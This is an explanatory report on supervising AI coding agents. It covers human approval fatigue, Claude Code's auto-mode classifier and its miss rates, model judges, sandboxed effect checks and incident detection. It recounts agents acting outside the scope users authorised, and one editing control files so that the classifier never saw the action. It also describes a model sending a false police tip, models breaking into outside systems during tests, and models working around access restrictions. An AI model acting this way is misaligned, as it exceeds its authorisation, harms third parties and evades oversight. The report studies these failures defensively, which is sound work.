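| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the reviewer sees everything |
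|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

While a reviewer is tiring, each additional review lowers their chance of catching each later dangerous action by two percentage points. If five dangerous actions are still to come, the reviewer will catch 0.1 fewer of them on average. The extra review is therefore worthwhile only if the action has at least a 10% chance of being dangerous, and most routine commands are much less likely to be dangerous than that.

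No people took part in this simulation. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and the finding that reviewing everything is worse follows from that assumption. The simulated reviewer never rests, and about two-thirds of the actions count as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The model also assumes that fresh reviewers catch everything, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% even early on. The decline in their catch rate supports the direction of Turan's argument but not the percentages. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a second simulation, in which the best approval policy changed with the assumed level of fatigue, and fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered.

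Evidence from real work also suggests that people get used to approving. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by agents in 2025. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the agents were updated during the year, and if their code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of code quality to rule out the possibility that the code got better.

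Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people more careful about approving actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, and this gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each person used agents.

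### Careful people who still miss the fault

More time would help reviewers only if they used it to look for the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that those tests covered only basic functions.

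Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which there were results, although they made at least one further check in 65 cases. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the fault, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

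Participants who missed the fault were also usually confident in their work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they gave a rating. Those who found the fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8 minutes. The success rate rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after participants had seen their first results, but confidence hardly changed. The tasks were small and the faults artificial, and the share of people who fixed a fault ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate is a poor guide to other kinds of work. The overconfidence is more worrying, because an organisation can't rely on reviewers to report that their reviews have stopped working.

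### Whether supervision wears down the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these failures are a predictable result of the job people have been given. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging many actions in quick succession. Under that load, people rely on rules of thumb and become prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

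Mitchell and colleagues argue that over time people lose the skills that supervision requires, because the agent now does the work that kept those skills in practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Developers may weaken supervision further if they train agents on users' approvals. A tired reviewer tends to approve whatever is easy to skim, so training could favour agents that produce confident summaries over those that invite scrutiny.

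One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and following a plan as it unfolds is much harder than evaluating a document. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation and that the explanation may be wrong.

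The tests above give good support to the argument about attention. The argument about lost skills is less certain, since much of its evidence comes from self-reports or from other kinds of work, such as essay writing. Dissanayake and colleagues found that skill matters, with beginners fixing 16.7% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57.1%, although those groups had only six and seven people. They found no link between experience with agents and success. If using agents had already dulled people's judgement, those with more experience might have done worse, but a study this small and short could easily have missed such an effect.

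Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating reviewers, grouping related actions into one review, and having people practise the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors, called canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's study was in effect a canary test, and any organisation could run one to measure how reliable its own reviewers are. Catching an error might also make reviewers more attentive, but perhaps not for long. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

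### Keeping approval for rare, irreversible actions

Organisations still have reasons to ask people for approval. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) cites an earlier recommendation to require human approval for consequential or irreversible actions, and 65% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' study wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Despite its results, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A few seconds of delay do little harm compared with losing a database, and the user may have information that is unavailable to any classifier, such as whether anybody still needs the data.

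The workload would be manageable. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, a coding agent would ask a person to approve an irreversible action about six times an hour, which would take three minutes of review. One person could in theory cover 20 agents, but would see 50 prompts in less than half an hour, and Anthropic's testers were catching very little by that point. With two agents, it would take more than four hours to reach 50 prompts.

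Rare prompts also have drawbacks. Bainbridge's irony applies to someone who approves two actions a day and has lost touch with the system, and even the testers' early rate of 17% would be a poor last defence. It might help if the prompt stated the effect ("this permanently deletes the live customer database and its backups") and looked different from routine requests. None of the studies above tested this, so the benefit is still a guess.

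Somebody also has to decide which actions count as irreversible. That list is a written policy, and like the rule against deleting production data, it can miss actions that do the same damage, in which case nobody is asked to approve them.

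## Using a model to judge actions against broad rules

A list of irreversible actions will nearly always be incomplete. People can instead state their aim in ordinary language, such as "block anything that would make production data unrecoverable", and have a language model, called a model judge, decide whether each action falls under it. The instruction is a standard in Kaplow's sense. A model judge can apply it in seconds but makes mistakes. In published tests, judges have missed from a few percent to over 90% of the actions they should have stopped, and unclear instructions account for much of that variation.

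### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode includes the classifier that caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. Exact rules apply first, so a command the user has specifically allowed or forbidden usually doesn't reach the classifier. Reading files and editing files inside the project folder also need no review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

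The classifier is a separate Claude model. It receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results that tools return, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Without those results, if the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

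Each review has up to two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it reviews the action again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. It is instructed to judge actions by their real effects. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model should evaluate the script's contents.

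By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, downloading code and running it, and force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a software project. Users can override many of these blocks by asking for the exact action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Users can't override hard denials this way. The built-in one covers sending data to outsiders, and organisations can add their own. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

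Users can also state limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier rereads the session for these limits at every check, so a limit can disappear if the software shortens a long session and drops the message that stated it. Anthropic's documentation recommends an exact deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. The original design ended the run if nobody was there to ask. According to the documentation as of November 2026, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so it can keep looking for an action the classifier will allow.

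### Anthropic's first tests

Anthropic first measured the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the 52 cases. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out.

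In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) sounds like permission, but it doesn't mention force-pushing. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every wording it tried did more harm than good.

The balance between the two kinds of error was also a choice. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. For a coding agent that acts every five seconds, that could mean about 60 needless blocks an hour, compared with about three if the rate were 0.4%.

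Anthropic has since changed the classifier. At Anthropic's request, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Some of the attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come only from patching known cases.

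### Requests that leave the scope unclear

An outside test in April 2026 produced a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files and code branches. Most requests left it unclear exactly which jobs, services, files or branches the user meant.

For each request, a fixed procedure used the ticket number, owner and environment to list the targets the agent was allowed to affect. Claude Opus then judged whether each of the 253 changes the agent attempted affected anything outside the list. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

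Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that went outside the list (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones. Agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode on and 29.7% with no permission checks.

Of the 115 misses, 51 never reached the classifier. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored objects in files inside the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited those files directly. Auto mode allows such edits because people can review them later through version control, which makes sense for source code but much less sense for a file that controls live jobs. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 actions it did review, or 70%.

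Many of those actions were wrong only because of a rule nobody had stated. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and a third coding agent, Qwen Code. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope. In 132 of these, the rule that made the action wrong appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. For example, one user asked an agent to delete old files from a range of tickets without saying whose, and the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own.

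Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating the permitted owner, environment and component, and resubmitted the same actions to the classifiers. Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 to 2, and it blocked far fewer acceptable actions.

| Test of auto mode | Actions it should have blocked | Missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
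| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81% | 20% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 24 | 67% | 42% |
| Yang and colleagues, scope stated | 24 | 8% | 2% |

If stating the scope had removed the same share of the classifier's misses in April as in the second study, about 56 of the 115 misses would have come from unclear authorisation, 51 from unreviewed file edits, and about eight from other causes. This estimate is rough because the models and software had changed by the second study and 24 actions is a small sample.

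The missing rule doesn't fully explain the classifier's mistakes. Under its instructions, anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and Anthropic's examples of actions to block include an agent guessing which job "cancel my job" refers to. Following those instructions strictly would have stopped many of these actions, even without knowing who owned what, but it would also have blocked many legitimate clean-ups, because the classifier couldn't tell the two apart. On the original requests, Claude Code's classifier blocked 46% of the actions outside the scope and 37% of those within it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

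### Harm in real sessions

None of these tests measures how much harm gets through in ordinary work. The flagged sessions from May and June 2026 come closer. Their rates of serious unrequested harm were 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% under manual approval. Anthropic's grading model scored each session from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for it. "Serious" meant a severity score of at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level tested.

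The percentages depend on which sessions Anthropic's safety systems flag. If the systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode than under manual approval, the auto mode percentage will be lower even if the mode is no safer. The comparison is modest evidence that auto mode does no worse than manual approval, but it can't show how large any benefit is.

### Showing the judge what a command does

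A clear rule does little to help a model judge an action if the model lacks the facts needed to apply it. When Yang and colleagues had nine models review the same actions, the models still missed 60% of the wrongful job cancellations after the scope was stated, because a cancellation command contains only the job's number. Once the models could also read the earlier tool results, which showed who owned each job, they missed 4%.

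Sometimes no earlier result shows what a command will do. The command `make clean` normally removes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a project file, which could make it delete the source code as well. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) described Caper, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it.

The agent works in an environment sealed off from the network. Before running a command there, Caper saves a copy of the environment. It then runs the command and records which files change, what the command prints and what connections it attempts. Software condenses this record, typically to about one kilobyte, and a model compares the effects with what the user asked for. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it doesn't, Caper restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason.

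Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 development tasks in which carrying out the request carelessly would cause harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval step, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. On 102 further tasks, where a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file, the figures were 71.6%, 62.7% and 7.8%. Their version of auto mode used GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier instead of a Claude model, so these aren't the error rates of the product people use. The comparison between methods is fairer, because harm on the second set fell from 62.7% to 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code, with the same models.

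The record of effects also reduced false alarms. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The approving model blocked 61.8% of the safe versions without the record and 1% with it. Having the model predict the effects from the command and its files reduced harm as much as observing them did, but left false alarms at 61.8%, apparently because a model can't confirm that a suspicious tool is safe without seeing what it does.

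The median decision took 3.2 seconds, and 95% took no more than 6.4. The same model took about as long without the evidence, and the sandbox added roughly half a second to each command it allowed. These decisions are thousands of times slower than the exact rule checks described earlier, and they would considerably lengthen a coding agent's typical five-second step. But they can run in parallel. If every action by Cursor's browser fleet needed a decision, the model would be working on about 51 at any moment, while human review would require 480 people.

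Restoring a saved copy of a sandbox can undo only what happened inside the sandbox. PocketOS's database was on a cloud host, and the agent deleted it with a request over the network. Caper would have blocked the connection and reported the attempt, but it couldn't have shown the judge what the request would do to the database. A malicious tool might also detect that it is in a sandbox and wait until it is outside to do harm. Neither set of tasks tested this.

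### Constitutions and model specifications

Developers write broad standards for the agent's own model as well as for its judge. A constitution or model specification is a long document that sets out how a model should behave and what it should prioritize. Developers use such documents in training, so the standard shapes what the agent proposes.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, arguing that judgement can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations in ways that fixed rules can't. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2026) said that models need to understand why the company wants certain behaviour to handle a wide range of unfamiliar cases. The company also believes that training a model on even a narrow behaviour often changes it in much broader ways, so imposing a rule without its reason may also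 affect how the model behaves where the rule doesn't apply.

The constitution acknowledges that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules. It says firm rules are better when mistakes would have severe consequences, when a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model. Deleting a live database meets the first condition, and sending data out, for which auto mode has a hard denial, arguably meets all three. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines on matters such as medical advice and cybersecurity, and these guidelines must not conflict with the constitution.

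In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where such documents break down. They randomly paired 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, then had models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its costs, with no caveats. An assistant probably can't both follow that instruction and give sound business advice.

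Twelve models answered these requests, and their answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios. Zhang and colleagues then had three models check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five broke it in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. When such different answers all break the specification, its requirements probably conflict, and Zhang and colleagues found direct contradictions when they read examples. Because they designed the requests to force a conflict, these percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary users run into one.

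The three checking models also disagreed with one another. Each pair gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa across all three was 0.42. The 9.7% figure relies on a majority vote. If one objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of scenarios in which all five models fail rises to 49.4%, with no change to the specification or the answers.

### The model's interpretation becomes part of the policy

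That jump supports the main objection to model judges, which is that they don't remove the specification problem but move it into the model's reading of the text. With an exact rule, a program gives the same verdict on the same facts until somebody edits the rule. A judge's verdict depends on the model too:

verdict = J(policy text, evidence, model)

Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same instructions and the same 143 out-of-scope actions, and the models' miss rates ranged from 29% to 87%. Even one model's results can vary. Claude Code's classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. Anthropic changed the default classifier from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 during 2026, and users can now choose another model. Each change of model may alter what the policy permits, even if the policy's wording stays the same.

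These errors are also harder to find. A reviewer can read a rule about deleting production data and notice that it doesn't define "production", but can't read a model's interpretation in the same way. Auto mode's first stage approves most actions without any written reasoning, so there is often nothing to inspect after it wrongly approves one. Written reasons, where they exist, can show how the error happened. When the scope was stated, Codex's checker correctly rated the user's authorisation as low for 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions. It still approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the action was reversible or small. It weighed the limit against the risk, although the user had meant the limit to be binding.

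A judge also protects less if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. The chance that a harmful action gets through is:

P(agent proposes it) × P(judge misses it, given that the agent proposed it)

The second term has to come from agents' actual mistakes. A judge that catches 94% of invented attempts to steal data may do much worse when a well-meaning agent misreads a vague request, because the judge has to interpret the same request. Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence of this. When they reran all the tasks with the scope stated, the three agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Leaving the scope unstated had led agents to propose such actions and the judge to approve them.

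It is less clear whether a checker misses more out-of-scope actions when its model is similar to the agent's. Qwen Code, which used the same model for both, missed 80% of these actions in the original runs, while Codex, which used two different OpenAI models, missed 93%. The products differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question, and a different checker model would still have had to work from the same incomplete request.

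### Unforeseen cases and revised text

Defenders of model judges can reply that exact rules fail too, and fail worst on cases nobody foresaw. Anthropic describes an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full control of the account. The classifier stopped both. A programmer could write an exact rule for either case, but probably only after it had happened once. Anthropic selected these examples, though, and they don't show how often a judge gets an unforeseen case right.

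People can also correct a judge by editing the text it reads. The customisable rules in auto mode are ordinary prose, and Anthropic advises users to write them as they would describe their systems to a new engineer. The model reads the current version whenever it reviews an action, so a correction needs no retraining or translation into code. Revising a constitution is different, because a constitution influences a model largely through training. A small edit can have a large effect. The sentence Yang and colleagues added cut misses from 58% to 9% and false alarms from 25% to 9%, pooled across all the models they tested.

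A more capable model did not make up for the lack of that sentence. When Yang and colleagues left the requests unchanged and gave Codex and Qwen Code stronger checkers, neither missed fewer actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to do the second-stage review and the software treats a refusal as a block. With that model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

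However, the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would have to work out the scope themselves, and Yang and colleagues didn't test incomplete or incorrect sentences. Better wording also doesn't fix every error, as Anthropic found with mistaken consent.

Auto mode's text has also become much more like a set of rules. It began with just over 20 block rules, and by November 2026 Anthropic's documentation listed about 45 kinds of blocked action, some of them very exact. One stops the agent from changing the latest saved version of the code if it has already shared that version, but another clause lets the agent reword the description of a version it created. Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards would predict this shift for cases that come up thousands of times.

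## Finding errors in the rules and releasing corrections

Anyone can edit a model judge's instructions in a minute, but somebody first has to find out that the instructions are wrong. To correct a rule, people have to notice the harm, trace it to the rule rather than to an agent that disobeyed the rule, change the rule, and put the new version into force. The revision delay is the total time these four steps take, so speeding up one step helps little if another takes most of the time.

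### A correction timed to the minute

Few organisations publish how long each step took. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, did so after an outage on 18 November 2025. The outage began with a faulty file that automatic checks used at machine speed, much as a runtime monitor uses its rules, though no agents were involved.

Cloudflare scores each web request for how likely it is that a bot sent it, and customers can write rules that block requests based on their scores. The scoring model depends on a file that lists the traits it should examine. Cloudflare's systems regenerate this file every five minutes and send it to every machine on the network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. A query used to build the file did not specify which of two sets of tables to read, so after the change it also returned duplicates from the second set,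 and the file doubled in size. The software that read the file had room for 200 traits, well above the 60 or so in normal use, and it crashed when the longer file arrived.

| Step | Began | Ended | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 11:28, first errors | 11:31, an automated test detects them | 3 minutes |
| Tracing | 11:31 | 13:37, engineers are confident that the file is the trigger | 2 hours 6 minutes |
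| Changing | 13:37 | 14:24, an older version of the file passes a test | 47 minutes |
| Releasing | 14:24 | 14:30, the older file is in use worldwide | 6 minutes |

The boundaries are approximate because several teams worked in parallel, and some services took until 17:06 to recover. Still, tracing clearly took the most time. Engineers first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again. This happened because only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each refresh could produce either a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, also went down at the same time by coincidence.

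Cloudflare could change the file fairly quickly because it had an earlier version that worked, but a rule that was wrong from the start has no working version to restore.

### Harm that nobody reports

Cloudflare noticed its problem within three minutes because websites had stopped working. When a rule lets an agent do something it shouldn't, there may be no such signal.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several things that Claude models did on real websites during tests and internal work. One model, which was making up example tasks and carrying them out on random web pages, sent an invented tip to a police website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police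 nine days after that, on 7 October. A coding agent that takes a step every five seconds would take about 1.2 million steps in 72 days of continuous work.

The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so the tip did little harm. But this also meant that no detective read it and asked who had sent it.

Other delays were longer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models got into the systems of three outside organisations, because a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic began looking for them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and had found all three by the next day, so almost all of the delay came before the search began. The two organisations that Anthropic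 could initially reach hadn't noticed anything. Only a public software registry detected a problem quickly. Its security systems removed a harmful package after about an hour, but 15 systems had downloaded and run it by then.

A sample of the records would probably have missed these incidents. Six of the 141,006 test runs in the July review involved an intrusion. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records, and only after the runs had finished.

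AI makes it possible to review every record, but a search can still miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the July review used AI agents to find the relevant records, and that the agents missed a set of them. Anthropic found these in August while assembling records for an outside evaluator, and discovered a fourth intrusion, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At one minute per record, one person working full-time would have needed about 77 years to review the 9.2 million.

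Anthropic has also built a classifier that monitors models in test environments. When it detects an escape attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For the kinds of behaviour it recognises, this cuts detection time from months to seconds. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic tested its newer tooling on the cases in the October report, and it blocked all of them. This is only modest evidence, because the tooling's builders knew about those cases.

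Faults in a rule are especially hard to detect this way. A monitor that looks for broken rules would not have flagged the police tip, since no rule clearly forbade it. To catch it, the monitor would have needed an instruction that covered more kinds of harm than the rules did, such as "tell someone if an agent gives false information to a real person". People can use an instruction that broad for detection even if it would be too vague for blocking, because a false alarm takes a reviewer a minute to check and doesn't stop any work.

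### Faulty rule or disobedient agent

The October report describes cases of both faulty rules and disobedience. Before the police tip, Anthropic had instructed the model not to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal details or make destructive submissions. Anthropic says these instructions "did not rule out form submissions", so the written policy had a gap. In other cases, a website required an access token or a fee and a model found a way around it. Anthropic places most of the behaviour it reports in this second category and calls it persistence, meaning the model works around a restriction when it should stop.

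Adding a rule against submitting forms might have prevented the tip, but it would do much less to stop a model that gets around restrictions it already knows about. If applied literally, the rule would also block searches, because a search box is a form, and an agent can't do much on the web without searching.

Often the rule and the agent are both partly at fault, and it can take weeks to work out how much each contributed. On 30 July, Anthropic judged that the three intrusions were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The models' instructions included a false statement that they had no internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. A month later, Anthropic also faulted the models for explaining away evidence that their targets were real and for being willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

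In September, almost seven weeks after it found the first three incidents, Anthropic reported a test that helps separate the two explanations. Researchers edited the record of one incident to include stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking them, even though it recognised that real harm had become more likely. Truthful instructions alone might therefore not have prevented the intrusion.

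Replaying an incident like this is probably the best general way to trace a fault. People change the part of the rule they suspect, keep everything else the same and run the case again. When Yang and colleagues stated the permitted scope of each request, coding agents stopped proposing actions outside it, which suggests the fault was in the requests. The intrusion continued after a similar change, which suggests the fault was in the model. This method is far easier to use with agents than with human staff, because a developer can run the same case a hundred times with no memory carried from one run to the next.

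A replay can still mislead people. Even if the harm stops once the rule is explicit, the agent may have been careless, since a sensible person might not have needed to be told. Adding a sentence for every such case would make the rule very long, and the agent would be just as careless in situations the rule doesn't mention.

### Rewriting a rule from feedback

Choi and colleagues built PolicyBank, a system that uses a language model to change how an agent interprets a rule after someone points out a mistake. To test it, they selected τ-bench tasks that four leading models consistently failed because of faults in the policy document. These faults were of three kinds.

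| Kind of gap | What the document says | What the answer key requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear scope | Travel insurance gives a full refund for health or weather reasons | Other legitimate unforeseen reasons count too |
| Missing exception | A customer may exchange an item for a different option of the same product | A customer with a broken item may have an identical replacement |
| False condition | Compensation for a delay depends on wanting to change or cancel | Compensation does not depend on that |

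They wrote three variants of each faulty task, 21 for the airline and nine for the shop. One variant is simpler than the original, another has a different customer, and the third adds distractions. An agent works through the whole benchmark in shuffled order, except that the variants come straight after their original task. This shows whether the agent can immediately apply a correction to a similar case.

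After each task, the system receives a pass or fail result and a sentence about what should have happened, for example that the agent should have offered compensation. In practice, a trusted developer or tester would provide this feedback. A second model then reads the feedback and the record of the task, and can add an entry to the agent's memory, revise an existing one or do nothing. Each entry covers one use of a tool, such as cancelling a booking that has insurance, and lists when it applies, what the agent must check, who is eligible and what to do. A person can read and check the entries.

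Choi and colleagues compared PolicyBank with three other memory systems. Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory learn from successful runs, and ReasoningBank also learns from failed ones. All three treat the policy document as correct. The table shows how often agents passed the variants on a single attempt.

| Domain and model | No memory | Synapse | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank | PolicyBank |
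|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 2% | 1% | 23% | 74% |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 33% | 31% | 45% | 72% |
| Shop, Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 39% | 64% | 83% |
| Shop, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 27% | 30% | 45% | 78% |

Two of the three existing systems had near-zero success in the top row, but elsewhere the three scored between 23% and 64%. Choi and colleagues' summary that the existing systems achieve near-zero success therefore fits only those two results. PolicyBank did best in every row. In the shop, Claude did worse with each of the other memory systems than with none, perhaps because examples of careful obedience to a faulty clause made it follow the clause more often.

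The best available comparison for PolicyBank is an agent that receives a correct clarification written by a person, which Choi and colleagues call the human oracle. With Gemini on the airline tasks, the oracle passed 90% of the variants and PolicyBank passed 74%, closing 82% of the gap between an agent with no memory and the oracle. When the same agent had to get a task right four times in a row, the oracle scored 87% and PolicyBank 48%, closing only about 55% of the gap. An airline using PolicyBank could therefore still pay a claim one day and refuse the same claim the next.

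PolicyBank also needs an explanation of what should have happened. When it was told only whether the agent had passed or failed, its score fell from 74% to 31%, and it never passed a variant four times in a row. A failure shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the faulty clause. Choi and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to ask for an explanation, since a developer who flags a failure would naturally give one. But a person who can explain the failure has already noticed the harm and decided what the organisation wants. PolicyBank then finds and rewrites the clause, which is useful, especially when the policy is long.

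The person giving feedback must also be trustworthy. If customers could supply the explanations, one could falsely tell the system that it should have paid a refund. Choi and colleagues leave the problem of false or malicious feedback to future work.

A more important limit on what the experiment shows about safety is that, in all three kinds of gap, the written policy is too strict and the agent refuses something it should allow. The test cases don't include rules that allow too much, like Railway's rule on deletions. Such rules are probably harder to correct through feedback, because a customer who is wrongly refused a refund will complain, while one who gets a refund by mistake has no reason to report it.

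One of PolicyBank's corrections produced a rule that was too loose. The agent had refused to refund an insured customer whose reason was neither health nor weather. After feedback, PolicyBank broadened the rule, and the agent passed the variants. A few tasks later, the agent used the broader rule to allow a voluntary cancellation that should not have qualified. A second correction separated unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. That distinction is still hard to apply, since the correct outcome in one of the variants is a refund for a customer who cites a "change of plans".

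### Why it is hard to check a change

People would like to know before release whether a correction will do what PolicyBank's first one did. If the rule is code, the question has an exact form. Let *x* stand for all the facts about an action. A change has made the rule more permissive if

there is an *x* such that new(*x*) = permit and old(*x*) = deny

For a short rule, a program can find every case that a correction changes by trying all the combinations of facts. The airline's compensation clause depends on five yes-or-no facts: whether the flight was late, whether the customer has status, insurance or a business-class seat, and whether they want to change or cancel. That makes 32 combinations. The original and corrected clauses give different results for seven of them. In six, a customer who wants to keep the booking now gets paid, which was the purpose of the correction. The seventh is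 the business-class passenger whom the correction left out. Someone at the airline could look through those seven cases in a minute and spot the omission.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional fact. With 40 facts there are about 1.1 trillion, and FORGE, at its measured speed of 24,000 decisions a second, would need about 530 days to try them all. Cleverer methods avoid trying every combination, but none is known to be fast in every case. If the old rule denied everything, for example, the question would be whether any combination of facts satisfies the new rule. This is the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves every case of it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of facts.

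The difficulty increases if actions can change permissions. In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no program can always determine whether someone could eventually obtain a particular permission in systems where users can pass permissions to one another. An agent that can create accounts or edit its own settings works in such a system. Citing other work on access control, Choi and colleagues call verifying policy changes intractable and note that experts usually have to inspect and repair such policies by hand.

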